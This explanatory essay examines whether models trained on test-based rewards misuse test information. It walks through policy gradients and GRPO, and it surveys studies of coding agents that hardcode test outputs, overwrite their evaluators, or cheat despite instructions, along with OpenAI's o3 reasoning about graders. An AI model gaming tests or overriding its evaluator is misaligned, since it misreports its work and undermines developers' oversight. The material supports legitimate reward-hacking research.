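# Whether learning from test-based rewards counts as illegitimate use of test information

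## How test results reach a model, and why the line is disputed

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring its attempts at a task with an automatic check, then updating the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of tests, each of which runs the model's code on an input and compares the output with the expected one. Tests cost little to run and need no human judge, which is much of the method's appeal.

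A model can also use tests as an answer key, by finding the expected outputs and writing code that returns them without computing anything. Programmers generally regard such code as illegitimate because its content came from the tests rather than the task. But tests influence every model trained with RLVR, even one that has never read a test, because different tests would have produced different weights, the numbers that determine a network's behavior. Whether this influence differs in kind from copying out of a test file is an open question. The answer affects what developers should forbid an agent to read and which benchmark scores deserve trust.

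### One function, solved twice

Take a small task: write a function `digit_sum(n)` that returns the sum of the decimal digits of a non-negative integer. Three tests check it. They expect 7 for the input 7, 4 for 40, and 6 for 123. One solution works for any such number:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    total = 0
    while n > 0:
        total += n % 10
        n //= 10
    return total
```

Another consists of a table:

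```python
def digit_sum(n):
    return {7: 7, 40: 4, 123: 6}[n]
```

The loop and the table both pass all three tests, but on the input 58 the loop returns 13 and the table raises an error. The table is an example of hardcoding, which means writing fixed outputs for particular inputs instead of a method that computes them. It is also a false positive, a wrong solution that the tests accept.

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the graded result. The grader is the program that checks the attempt and returns a score, which here is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. The loop and the table get the same score. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes passing unit tests as a proxy for working code, and the table is a minimal example of the gap between that proxy and the goal.

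Graders for larger jobs follow the same plan. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a paper on how coding models cheat, describes how developers build training tasks from public code repositories. They take an old version of a project, give the model a description of a bug, and hold back tests that fail on the old version and pass on a fixed one. To determine the reward, they run those hidden tests on the code as the model leaves it. The known hacks listed in the paper include special-casing the test inputs (as in the table example), deleting tests, and making the program exit early with a success status. Training reinforces any of these just as it would a real solution.

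The obvious way to arrive at the table is to read the test file. A model that cannot read it would have to guess which three inputs the grader uses. It could still work out the outputs, since anyone who understands the task knows that the digits of 123 add up to 6, so only the choice of inputs has to come from the tests. The use of test information is clearer when a test is wrong. If the third test expected 5 for 123, no correct method would satisfy it, and a model whose code returned 5 would almost certainly have taken the number from the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a setting that uses easy programming problems with one incorrect test case each, and it counts code that passes every test as gaming.

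### Where the tests enter the update

RLVR usually relies on a policy-gradient method. The policy is the model seen as a rule for producing outputs, fixed by its weights θ at a given moment. Write J(θ) for the average reward that the policy earns. The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that average fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; R(\tau)\right]$$

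Here τ is one episode, and s_t is the model's full input at step t: the prompt, the text it has produced so far, and the contents of any file it has opened. The next piece of text it produces is a_t, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy assigns to that piece. R(τ) is the grader's score for the whole episode.

Each term in the sum is a direction in which the weights could move to make one step of the episode more likely. The score multiplies every term, so an episode that scores 1 moves the weights toward repeating it, while one that scores 0 has no effect on them.

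The formula follows from the definition of average reward, which is a sum over all possible episodes of probability times score. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so each episode's score is a constant factor when the sum is differentiated. The identity ∇P = P ∇log P then turns the result back into an average, which a developer can estimate by sampling episodes. The developer doesn't have to differentiate the grader or inspect its workings. Whether the grader is three tests, three thousand tests or a person pressing a button, the update receives one number per episode.

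If the tests stay hidden, they enter the formula only through R(τ). If the model can open the test file, they also enter through s_t, because the model conditions on their contents when it chooses its next words. The first route, selection across episodes, changes the weights so that rewarded outputs become more likely, without showing the model any test. The second, within-episode access, lets the model read test contents, grader code or test results while it works on the task. A single training run can involve both, and an agent with permission to overwrite its tests can also interfere with R(τ).

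In practice developers often compare attempts with one another. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several attempts at the same task and measures each against the group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at `digit_sum` and two of them pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

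- for each of the two passing attempts, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- for each of the six failing attempts, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The advantage replaces R(τ) in the formula. The update now raises the probability of the text in the passing attempts and lowers it for the failing ones, with each pass weighted three times as heavily as each failure. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, but that limit doesn't use the tests. The tests affect the weights only when attempts receive different rewards. If all eight attempts had passed, or all eight had failed, every reward would have equaled the mean and every advantage would have been zero.

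Suppose one of the two passing attempts is the loop and the other is the table, which the model copied from the test file. Both receive +1.73, so the update makes the model more likely to write loops and also more likely to open the test file and copy from it. If the model had been unable to open the file, the update would still have reinforced whatever passed, but none of that text would have been copied from a test.

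### The provenance criterion and an argument against it

People usually object to a table of hardcoded answers because of where the answers came from. Under this provenance criterion, a hardcoded answer is illegitimate when its content came from the tests rather than the task. The criterion has a good deal to recommend it, because it allows for legitimate tables, which a flat ban on lookup tables would not. For example, a function that returns the number of days in each month of a non-leap year may well be a table of twelve values, and no reviewer would object, because the task itself determines those values.

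Applied to a model trained with RLVR, however, the criterion seems to condemn far too much:

1. Hardcoding is illegitimate because the content of the answer came from the tests and not from the task.
2. The weights of a model trained with RLVR also depend on the tests. Had the tests accepted and rejected different attempts, the updates would have been different, and so would the weights.
3. Everything the model writes depends on its weights, so the content of everything it writes came in part from the tests.
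4. Therefore every solution the model writes is tainted, including an honest loop for `digit_sum`.

A developer who believed step 4 would have to discard every model that had ever learned from a test result. The argument is more useful as a challenge to find its flaw. One obvious candidate is the phrase "came from", which describes the copying of a value in step 1 but a causal influence spread over many updates in step 3. Distinguishing the two senses is not enough without an explanation of why one kind of dependence is objectionable and the other is fine.

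Five explanations are available. The division is an analytical one; the replies overlap, and a person could hold several of them together.

- The model never sees the reward. The grader's score multiplies a gradient after the episode is over, and no part of any test is among the things the model reads as it writes.
- Reward instills general methods and not particular answers. Across thousands of tasks with different tests, training keeps what helps on many of them, such as the habit of looping over digits.
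- The developer authorized this signal for learning. Someone who builds a grader and trains on its scores has agreed to that use of the tests, and has not thereby agreed to an agent's opening the test file.
- The signal carries too little information. A pass-or-fail verdict is worth at most one bit per episode, much less than it would take to spell out a file of expected outputs.
- What matters is how a model uses information, not where the information came from. The table is bad because it fails on 58, and it would be just as bad if the model had worked out the three entries unaided.

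Under the replies about visibility, generality and quantity, the provenance criterion still applies, but test content does not reach the weights in the sense it requires. The replies about authorization and use replace the criterion with a different rule. The replies can also lead to different verdicts on the same case. A developer could train a model on `digit_sum` alone, with hidden tests, for so many episodes that it settles on code fitted to 7, 40 and 123. The visibility and authorization replies would both permit this training, since the model never read a test and the developer authorized every update. The generality reply would not, because the model learned a particular answer instead of a method, and its code would fail on 58.

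### Turner on what reward does

The claim about visibility closely resembles one in an older debate over what reinforcement learning does to an agent. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) discusses what agents come to want through policy-gradient training. It does not address whether using tests is legitimate, but it describes the same mechanism as the formula above.

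Turner argues that reward is a schedule of reinforcement, which makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation and so "chisels cognitive grooves" into the agent. Many textbooks instead describe a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximize reward, which Turner thinks gets the role of reward wrong. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot drops litter into a bin, the press strengthens whatever computation led to the act, perhaps something like "if there is trash in the middle of the visual field, grab it". The robot doesn't need to think about the button for this to happen. Turner concludes that such agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner answers the objection that training selects for reward, and so must produce agents that pursue it, by pointing to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced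 humans who mostly pursue other things.

In the code example, the +1.73 only sets how strongly the weights change, and the model never sees it unless someone feeds the score back as input. A textbook kind of experiment shows the difference. A simple network with no input is trained to choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. If training then stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left, because training only made that choice more likely. A network with memory that receives its own past rewards as input, and has trained through many such switches, changes levers after a few unrewarded pulls, even with its weights frozen. In the terms used above, the reward has moved from R(τ) into s_t.

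Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised the main objection to Turner in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should eventually come to favor reward-seeking. Steve Byrnes replied that the two may coincide in an agent's early experience, and that training could then settle on task completion before any difference appears. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible where reward and task keep diverging in small ways.

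Coding is such a domain because test suites contain mistakes. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates outputs. An agent that cares only about passing the correct tests earns less reward than it could by also passing the erroneous ones. The selection pressure Christiano described is therefore real, but its effect is less certain. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many current models probably finish training without hacks that reward would have favored, because they never happened to try them.

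Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models follow graders over their developer. They took saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact Python notation for building lists) while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, and the other's reversed these preferences. If the first copy then writes comprehensions far more often than the second, the model is following the grader over the developer. This gap trended upward over the run, while the gaps for pairs of authorities that did not include a grader stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. To check the measure, the researchers applied it to the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b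 and to a version of it that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. The gap on comprehensions was 33 points for the original and 86 for Redwood's version.

In a separate test, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number and also given stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

This does not change Turner's description of the update, in which the score is a multiplier, but it weakens the inference that a trained model takes no account of its grader. A model can learn about graders from its pretraining text, have what it learned reinforced over thousands of graded tasks, and act on it without reading a single test. Turner granted part of this in 2025, saying the original essay had overlooked that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Turner's narrower claim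 survives for now, because it denied only that models value the grader's approval for its own sake, while Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it values that approval as a means to something else.

### Task gaming and misspecified rewards

Much of the literature uses "reward hacking" for both copying from tests and learning from faulty rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the term as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. This definition fits a robot that learns to trigger a sensor during training, but it fits a deployed coding agent less well, because no reward function is running when a customer asks for a bug fix. A 2026 essay, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, proposes replacing the term with two others.

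Task gaming is cheating on a task specified in the prompt, regardless of what training led to the behavior. In one of the essay's examples, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what the script did. After some failed attempts, the model made the script copy the reference model and add random noise to the copy's weights, so that it looked as if training had taken place. A reader can recognize this as gaming from the transcript alone.

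Misspecified-reward exploitation is scoring well in training through behavior the developer would not have wanted rewarded. A transcript alone cannot establish it, because it also depends on the reward the model trained on and the reward the developer should have used. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the underlying idea. A proxy reward is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The three tests for `digit_sum` fail that condition. A policy that writes the loop in 60% of attempts and broken code in the rest averages 0.6 on the tests and is correct 60% of the time. If it changes to 10% loops, 80% tables that pass the tests but are not correct, and 10% broken code, its test average rises to 0.9 while its correctness drops to 10%.

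Exploiting the reward and cheating on the task in a prompt coincide when a model in training hardcodes a table of answers, passes the tests, and so learns to write more tables. But either can happen without the other. A model trained against a rating system that overrates flattery becomes sycophantic, which exploits the reward without cheating on any task in a prompt. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites work in which models learned to game tasks even though every outcome label in their training was correct, and other work in which training on documents about reward hacking was enough to cause it. A habit of hardcoding is therefore poor evidence that a grader once rewarded hardcoding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* makes much the same distinction between reward hacking during training and "deployment-time specification gaming", while noting that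 the first may often cause the second.

Task gaming corresponds only loosely to within-episode access, and misspecified-reward exploitation only loosely to selection across episodes. An agent that opens a test file to find out what its function should be called has within-episode access but isn't gaming the task. Similarly, a policy that selection has moved toward correct loops hasn't exploited a misspecified reward. Both terms depend on what a user or developer intended, whereas the provenance criterion depends only on where the content of an answer came from. If a user wanted only those three values and asked for a table copied from the tests, the table would match the user's intent but still violate the provenance criterion.

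According to the essay, its distinction would become less clear for a model that could infer how training assigns reward and that cared about reward as such. Such a model would treat training as one more task with a metric to beat. The essay's author knew of no model like that. The late o3 versions come closer than anything the essay describes, but Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether those versions cared about reward as such.

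## An agent that reads or rewrites its own tests

Most programmers would agree that a coding agent should not copy expected outputs from a test file or change the file so that its code passes, but they might disagree about why. The fault could be where the agent got the information, what it did with it, or that it broke an instruction. The clearest cases involve all three, so finding out which ones matter requires cases where only one or two are present.

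### Reading the tests is often allowed

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EVILGENIE*, a benchmark that makes cheating easy. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and gave each agent a folder containing the problem, a solution template, most of the test cases and a script to run them. The agent had ten minutes and could open, edit or run any file. When a test failed, the script printed the input and the expected output, so even an agent that debugged normally would see some of the answers.

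Within-episode access was therefore part of the design, and reading the tests did not count against an agent. Gabor and colleagues counted an attempt as reward hacking if the code handled test cases without solving the general problem, or if the agent tampered with the tests or the script. They put heuristic solutions, which have some real structure but don't solve the problem in general, in a separate category of misaligned behavior. For nine problems, which they call ambiguous, the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. These are the rates for three commercial coding agents:

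| Behavior | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoding, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changing the tests, 145 clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoding, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The last row represents only four, three and two attempts, but the jump is large for every agent. One of the ambiguous problems shows why. Given a number N, it asks for a pair of integers with a certain property. When N is 1, any pair whose second member is 1 is correct, but the tests accept only the pair 20250126 and 1. No reasoning about the problem leads to 20250126, so a program that returns it must have got it from a test case. But if the program also solved the problem properly for every other N, it would be correct on every input. Returning that pair would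 therefore be illegitimate under the provenance criterion but acceptable under a rule about correct behavior. Gabor and colleagues say it is debatable what an agent should do with such a problem.

In one of the heuristic solutions, by contrast, Claude Code solved small inputs by brute force and returned 0 for all larger ones, explaining in a code comment that the answer to most large test cases was probably 0. The 0 came from a guess about the tests, not from the tests themselves, but the program is wrong in either case.

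Gabor and colleagues looked for cheating in three ways. They held out up to ten test cases per problem, which the agent never saw; they checked whether the agent had edited the test files; and they used language models to judge the final code. A person then reviewed whatever these methods flagged. The language models were highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests added very little.

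The reported percentages correspond to small numbers of attempts. Of the three agents' 435 attempts at clear problems, nine passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Two of these were confirmed hacks, three were other misaligned solutions, and four were legitimate attempts of the kind that are too slow or miss an edge case. This check missed three more confirmed hacks. Two of them failed some of the visible tests as well, and in the third, Gemini changed the test files but its code still passed the held-out tests. There may also have been hacks that nobody found, because people checked only a sample of the attempts that no method had flagged.

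A judge saw the problem statement and the final code, but not which files the agent had opened. It could recognize hardcoding without knowing where the values came from, which suggests that the fault is largely visible in what the code does. The judge would not flag an agent that read a failing test, noticed a forgotten edge case and fixed it with a general rule. A strict reading of the provenance criterion would forbid this, even though programmers do it every day.

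### NIST's standard is the evaluator's purpose

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used a language model to search its past evaluation logs for cheating, and had people check each successful case. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement.

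They divide it into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the solution and that it would not have in the realistic setting. This differs from contamination of the training data and can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model. In grader gaming, the agent's work scores highly without accomplishing the intended task.

Both occurred on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past bugs in open-source software. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed, but in two tasks OpenAI's o3 used it to read a newer version of the library where the bug was already fixed. In five of 498 tasks, o4-mini passed the tests with changes that would not have worked as real fixes. The search found no such case for the other four models.

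Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman report it in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, the lower bounds were 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. The rate was at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to exploit a particular software flaw but sometimes produced the required effect without it. CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes across benchmarks and models. All five models tested on SWE-bench Verified edited test files at least once, but this didn't raise their scores because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

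NIST's criterion is the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an instruction or understood that its solution was unwelcome. This suits an institute that wants valid measurements, because a score obtained through a loophole is misleading even if no rule forbade the loophole. The criterion is less suited to judging an agent's conduct, because a model may have no way of knowing which resources the evaluator meant it to use. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue.

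Solution contamination is a more careful version of the provenance criterion. It depends on whether a programmer doing the real job would have the information. Programmers usually have their project's tests, but they don't have bug fixes that haven't been written yet.

Even this version barely covers an agent that rewrites its tests. Such an agent could replace the tests without opening them, so no content would pass from the tests to its answer. Rewriting interferes with the measurement by corrupting the verdict, R(τ) in the notation used earlier. "Illegitimate use of test information" is therefore too narrow a name for the whole case, because it describes copying from the tests but not rewriting them.

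### How training creates the habit

An experiment with LeetCode programming problems shows how a model can learn to rewrite its own tests. Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in an environment with a deliberate flaw that let the model's code overwrite the function that evaluated it. The prompt named the function but did not mention that the model could overwrite it. Before training, the model overwrote the function or tried to in only 0.09% of responses.

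The model discovered the flaw after about 80 to 100 training steps. At the end of the 200-step run, it overwrote the function and gave a wrong solution in about 79% of evaluations. In another 14%, it overwrote the function even though its solution was correct. The hacking rate was about zero for both the original model and a copy trained on the same problems without the flaw.

GRPO can turn a rare hack into a common behavior because it reinforces a passing attempt most strongly when every other attempt in the group fails. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, 15 fail honestly, and one passes by overwriting the evaluator. Ignoring small formatting rewards, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the hack's advantage is (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ +3.87. If seven of the other attempts had solved the problem honestly, half the group would have passed,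 and each pass would have had an advantage of only +1.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this dependence more directly. They trained two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode problems, and gave them write access to the evaluator without prompting them to use it. The unit tests were not in the prompt. In both models, and with each of five random seeds, training went through three phases:

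- For roughly the first 10 steps, a large share of attempts tried to rewrite the evaluator, and most of them failed.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models turned to solving the problems, with little success.
- After about step 25, they returned to rewriting with a different approach that worked, and it came to dominate the rest of training.

When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama solved fewer of them and did return to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to hacking. This is good evidence that models return to hacking because they get too little reward from honest solutions, at least when the models are small and have access to the evaluator.

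However, Qwen3-4B almost never tried to overwrite its evaluator before training, while the models Wu and Tang used often tried from the first step. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model tries. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could also tamper with the test code or the puzzle itself. Reinforcement learning alone led only two of them to cheat. In a second experiment, the researchers took models that had not learned to cheat and first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini. About 1.2% of these examples contained cheating, because a filter had kept every example with a passing test result. Most of the larger models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one ended with a cheating rate above 96%.

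In all these experiments, the model commits the illegitimate act within a single episode, but training across episodes is what leads it to do so. As the reply about visibility in the previous section holds, the model never sees its reward, yet it still learns to tamper with the source of that reward. So the reply may correctly describe how an update works without showing that the resulting policy will leave its tests alone. The reply about authorization does somewhat better here. A developer who trains on test results has agreed to let those results shape the weights, but once the model has replaced the evaluator, the model determines its own score.

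The instruction criterion fits these runs badly. The models had write access, and the descriptions of both LeetCode setups mention no rule against using it, but few people would conclude from this that the rewriting was fine. The quality of the final code doesn't determine whether it was fine either. In 14% of its evaluations, Qwen3-4B wrote a correct solution and still overwrote the evaluator, and a reviewer could accept the solution while objecting to the overwriting.

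Training also reinforced attempts to overwrite the evaluator when they accompanied correct solutions. In one variant, the researchers used a perfect detector to remove every successful hack from the updates. Hacking still crept up to 0.9%, as these attempts persisted alongside correct code and became more common. Penalizing hacks instead of just removing them kept the rate near zero.

### Telling an agent what the grader accepts

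An agent can also become more willing to cheat without any change to its weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave released models programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed each agent not to modify or bypass tests or special-case their inputs and, if the task was impossible as specified, to stop and explain why.

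Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. An automatic check that used the faulty tests had labeled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The contrast between 7% and 94% exaggerates the effect of the teammate's cheat, because agents in teams were also given a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be labeled accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 cheated, even in a team. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats that agents could see, and the rate for the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, rose from 44% with none to 96% with one. So a large part of the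 increase came from telling agents how their code would be labeled, before they had seen anyone cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may give the agent a method by showing it working code. The experiments that changed only the label support the first explanation. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But most agents still copied, which fits the second explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Both explanations are probably partly right.

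The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a separate incident with 100 Google DeepMind agents, in which 9% dismissed the rules outright and another 5% cheated after first refusing. One agent that had first refused reasoned that the threat in its prompt looked like a bluff, because its peers had submitted invalid proofs without consequence. These agents cheated at a much lower rate than Vaid's teams, but 62% of them never noticed the exploit.

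Telling a model what a grader accepts and reinforcing the model for doing it can both make the same act more likely. But a sentence about acceptance enters only s_t, whereas reinforcement changes the weights, which carry over into every later conversation. Vaid's results reflect this difference. When some agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record this time, they cheated on it 70% of the time if the first record had shown an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if it had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, overwrote without anything in its context saying that overwriting had been rewarded before.

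An agent can read an acceptance label, compare it with the rule in its instructions and report the conflict, as Claude did. It can't do this with a training update, because the update changes its output probabilities directly.

The label makes no difference under the provenance criterion, however, because that criterion considers only where an answer came from. The agents had access to the test file, including its wrong value, whether or not they saw a label, and "accepted" reveals no expected output. Code that special-cased the faulty test took its content from that file whether the rate was 7% or 94%, and the rule against special-casing was the same. The label changed only the agents' evidence about how the grader would respond.

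### Fixed reflexes or a pursuit of reward

Whether such evidence matters outside Vaid's setting depends on what training leaves in a model, which became disputed in 2026. One side distinguishes reflexes from the flexible pursuit of reward by how each responds to new evidence. A reflex persists when the reason for it disappears. For example, a model that learned in training to write in a way some judge liked may keep writing that way after a user explains that it is irritating, and even after agreeing with the user. A model that pursued reward flexibly would work out what the new situation rewards and change its behavior.

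On this view, almost all the bad habits people meet in everyday use are reflexes, and models pursue reward flexibly mainly when a task looks like a graded exercise. The main evidence comes from ordinary use, where models that cheat heavily on benchmarks often do useful programming work without trying to cheat. If they sought reward everywhere, they would waste much of their time looking for a grader that isn't there. The view also draws on some informal trials in which agents that saw a running score fixated on it, while agents given the same criteria as guidance came closer to what the user wanted. These are one person's observations, and other heavy users describe cheating as fairly common in routine work.

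The reply came from researchers who study metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's narrative. During a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, metagaming increased on both capability and alignment evaluations, and longer reasoning did not explain the increase. On an impossible coding task, it appeared in 62.1% of samples late in that training and in 58.3% of samples from the deployed model. One of the researchers argued that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cited the contrastive-belief experiments by Højmark and colleagues. Those experiments also showed that a late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned from invented documents that graders reward honesty or that they reward task completion.

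A follow-up, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, gave models hints about what earned reward that conflicted with direct instructions. The late checkpoint followed the hints more often than an early one or the production model did. It sometimes followed them even when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did. The model also decoded hints written in a very obscure programming language, so it probably wasn't just giving a fixed response to a familiar cue.

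The defender of the reflex view accepted that models adapt to graders in some settings, but still disputed how far this extends into ordinary use and whether metagaming is a clear concept. Someone who assigns a task may well want the model to think about how they will judge the result, and the prompt often doesn't reveal whether they do. The researcher conceded that the concept was loose. Explicit metagaming also seems rare in deployment. OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with its coding agent, though a model could metagame without writing it down.

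The experiments give mixed evidence about whether models rewrite tests from habit or to gain reward. When Qwen3-4B overwrote tests alongside correct solutions, it seems to have acted by reflex, since overwriting added nothing to the score, although a model unsure of its answer might do the same as a precaution. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model can hack from a narrow learned habit without reasoning about reward. Vaid's agents seem more flexible, because they behaved differently when a label changed, but they may have been responding to apparent permission from their team rather than to expected reward. The shift in approach that Wu and Tang observed can't settle the question, because the model's weights were changing at the same time.

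If training mostly leaves the model with reflexes, access to tests is still fairly easy to separate from selection by them. Past tests have shaped the model, but it isn't looking for information about the current ones. A developer can make the test files unreadable and restore them before grading. Any remaining attempts to read or edit them out of habit will then fail, much as the edits to SWE-bench test files did.

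If training produces a model that pursues reward flexibly, file permissions protect much less. The model can use any clue about the grader, such as a label in a shared record or a stray line of metadata, and it can also guess. On OpenAI's impossible coding task, the late o3 checkpoint's reasoning included speculation about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and catch its way around the requirements, though it had no access to any such tests. A solution fitted to that guess would contain nothing copied from a test, so the provenance criterion would allow it, even though the model had written it to satisfy the grader rather than to do the task.

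## Program repair guided only by pass or fail

A solution can be fitted to its tests even when the system that produced it cannot guess what they are. Software engineers saw this problem in automatic bug-repair tools years before anyone trained language models on test results. The best known of these tools is GenProg, which Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009). It makes random changes to a faulty program and keeps the variants that pass more tests, so it needs no formal specification of what the program should do.

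The early results looked impressive. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects at about $8 each. The defects came from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014). *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) examined repairs to 16 programs and concluded that they "are not fragile input memorizations". This was probably true, but a patch can fit its tests without memorizing inputs.

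### The search loop

GenProg starts from a program, the tests it passes and at least one test it fails. The passing tests represent behavior to preserve, and the failing ones represent the bug. The search then runs as follows:

1. Run the tests and record which statements each one executes. Statements that a failing test executes become candidates for editing.
2. Generate a population of random patches. Each patch deletes code, or inserts or substitutes code copied from elsewhere in the same program.
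3. Apply each patch, run the tests, and score the patch by a weighted count of the tests it passes.
4. Pick patches for the next round at random, favoring high scores, then recombine and mutate them.
5. Stop when some patch passes every test or time runs out. Strip any edits that the successful patch doesn't need.

This loop never reads a test file or builds a model of what the tests contain. Its first step uses the path each test takes through the program, which is slightly more information than pass or fail. The search uses that path only to decide where to edit, and the path contains no expected outputs.

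The score also gives the search little information. Most of the 105 defects had a single failing test, so the only possible improvement was to pass it. With no partial progress to reward, an evolutionary search can become a random one. RSRepair, a rival tool, tried random edits without evolution, and its developers reported that it found patches faster.

### A deletion that passes

Suppose a bank's software contains this function:

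```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount >= balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    return balance - amount
```

The comparison should be `>`, since customers are allowed to empty their accounts. Three tests check that `withdraw(100, 30)` returns 70, `withdraw(50, 20)` returns 30 and `withdraw(80, 80)` returns 0. The function passes the first two and raises an error on the third. If the search deletes the `if` statement, all three tests pass, but a customer with a balance of 50 can then withdraw 500, leaving −450.

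This patch is a false positive, like the lookup table for `digit_sum`, but it contains no numbers from the tests or any other new content. The tests determined only which edit survived, so the patch has no copied content that would violate the provenance criterion.

A fourth test could require an error when someone withdraws 500 from a balance of 50. The deletion would fail this test, but the search would be no closer to the right answer. GenProg copies and removes existing code without altering the expressions inside it, so it can't turn `>=` into `>`. The search ends with no patch unless the correct check appears elsewhere in the program.

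### What GenProg's patches did

The results were similar on the real benchmark. Qi, Long and colleagues reexamined the published patches from GenProg, RSRepair and a third tool, AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches gave the right outputs even on the test inputs.

The other 304 passed because of faulty checks. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with a success status. The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran it on the patched version, so a patch could break the script meant to test it. One accepted patch that Qi and colleagues cite, `main(){ exit(0); }`, makes PHP quit at once and report success. Language models sometimes pass tests the same way, by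 making a program exit early, but GenProg produced this patch through random edits.

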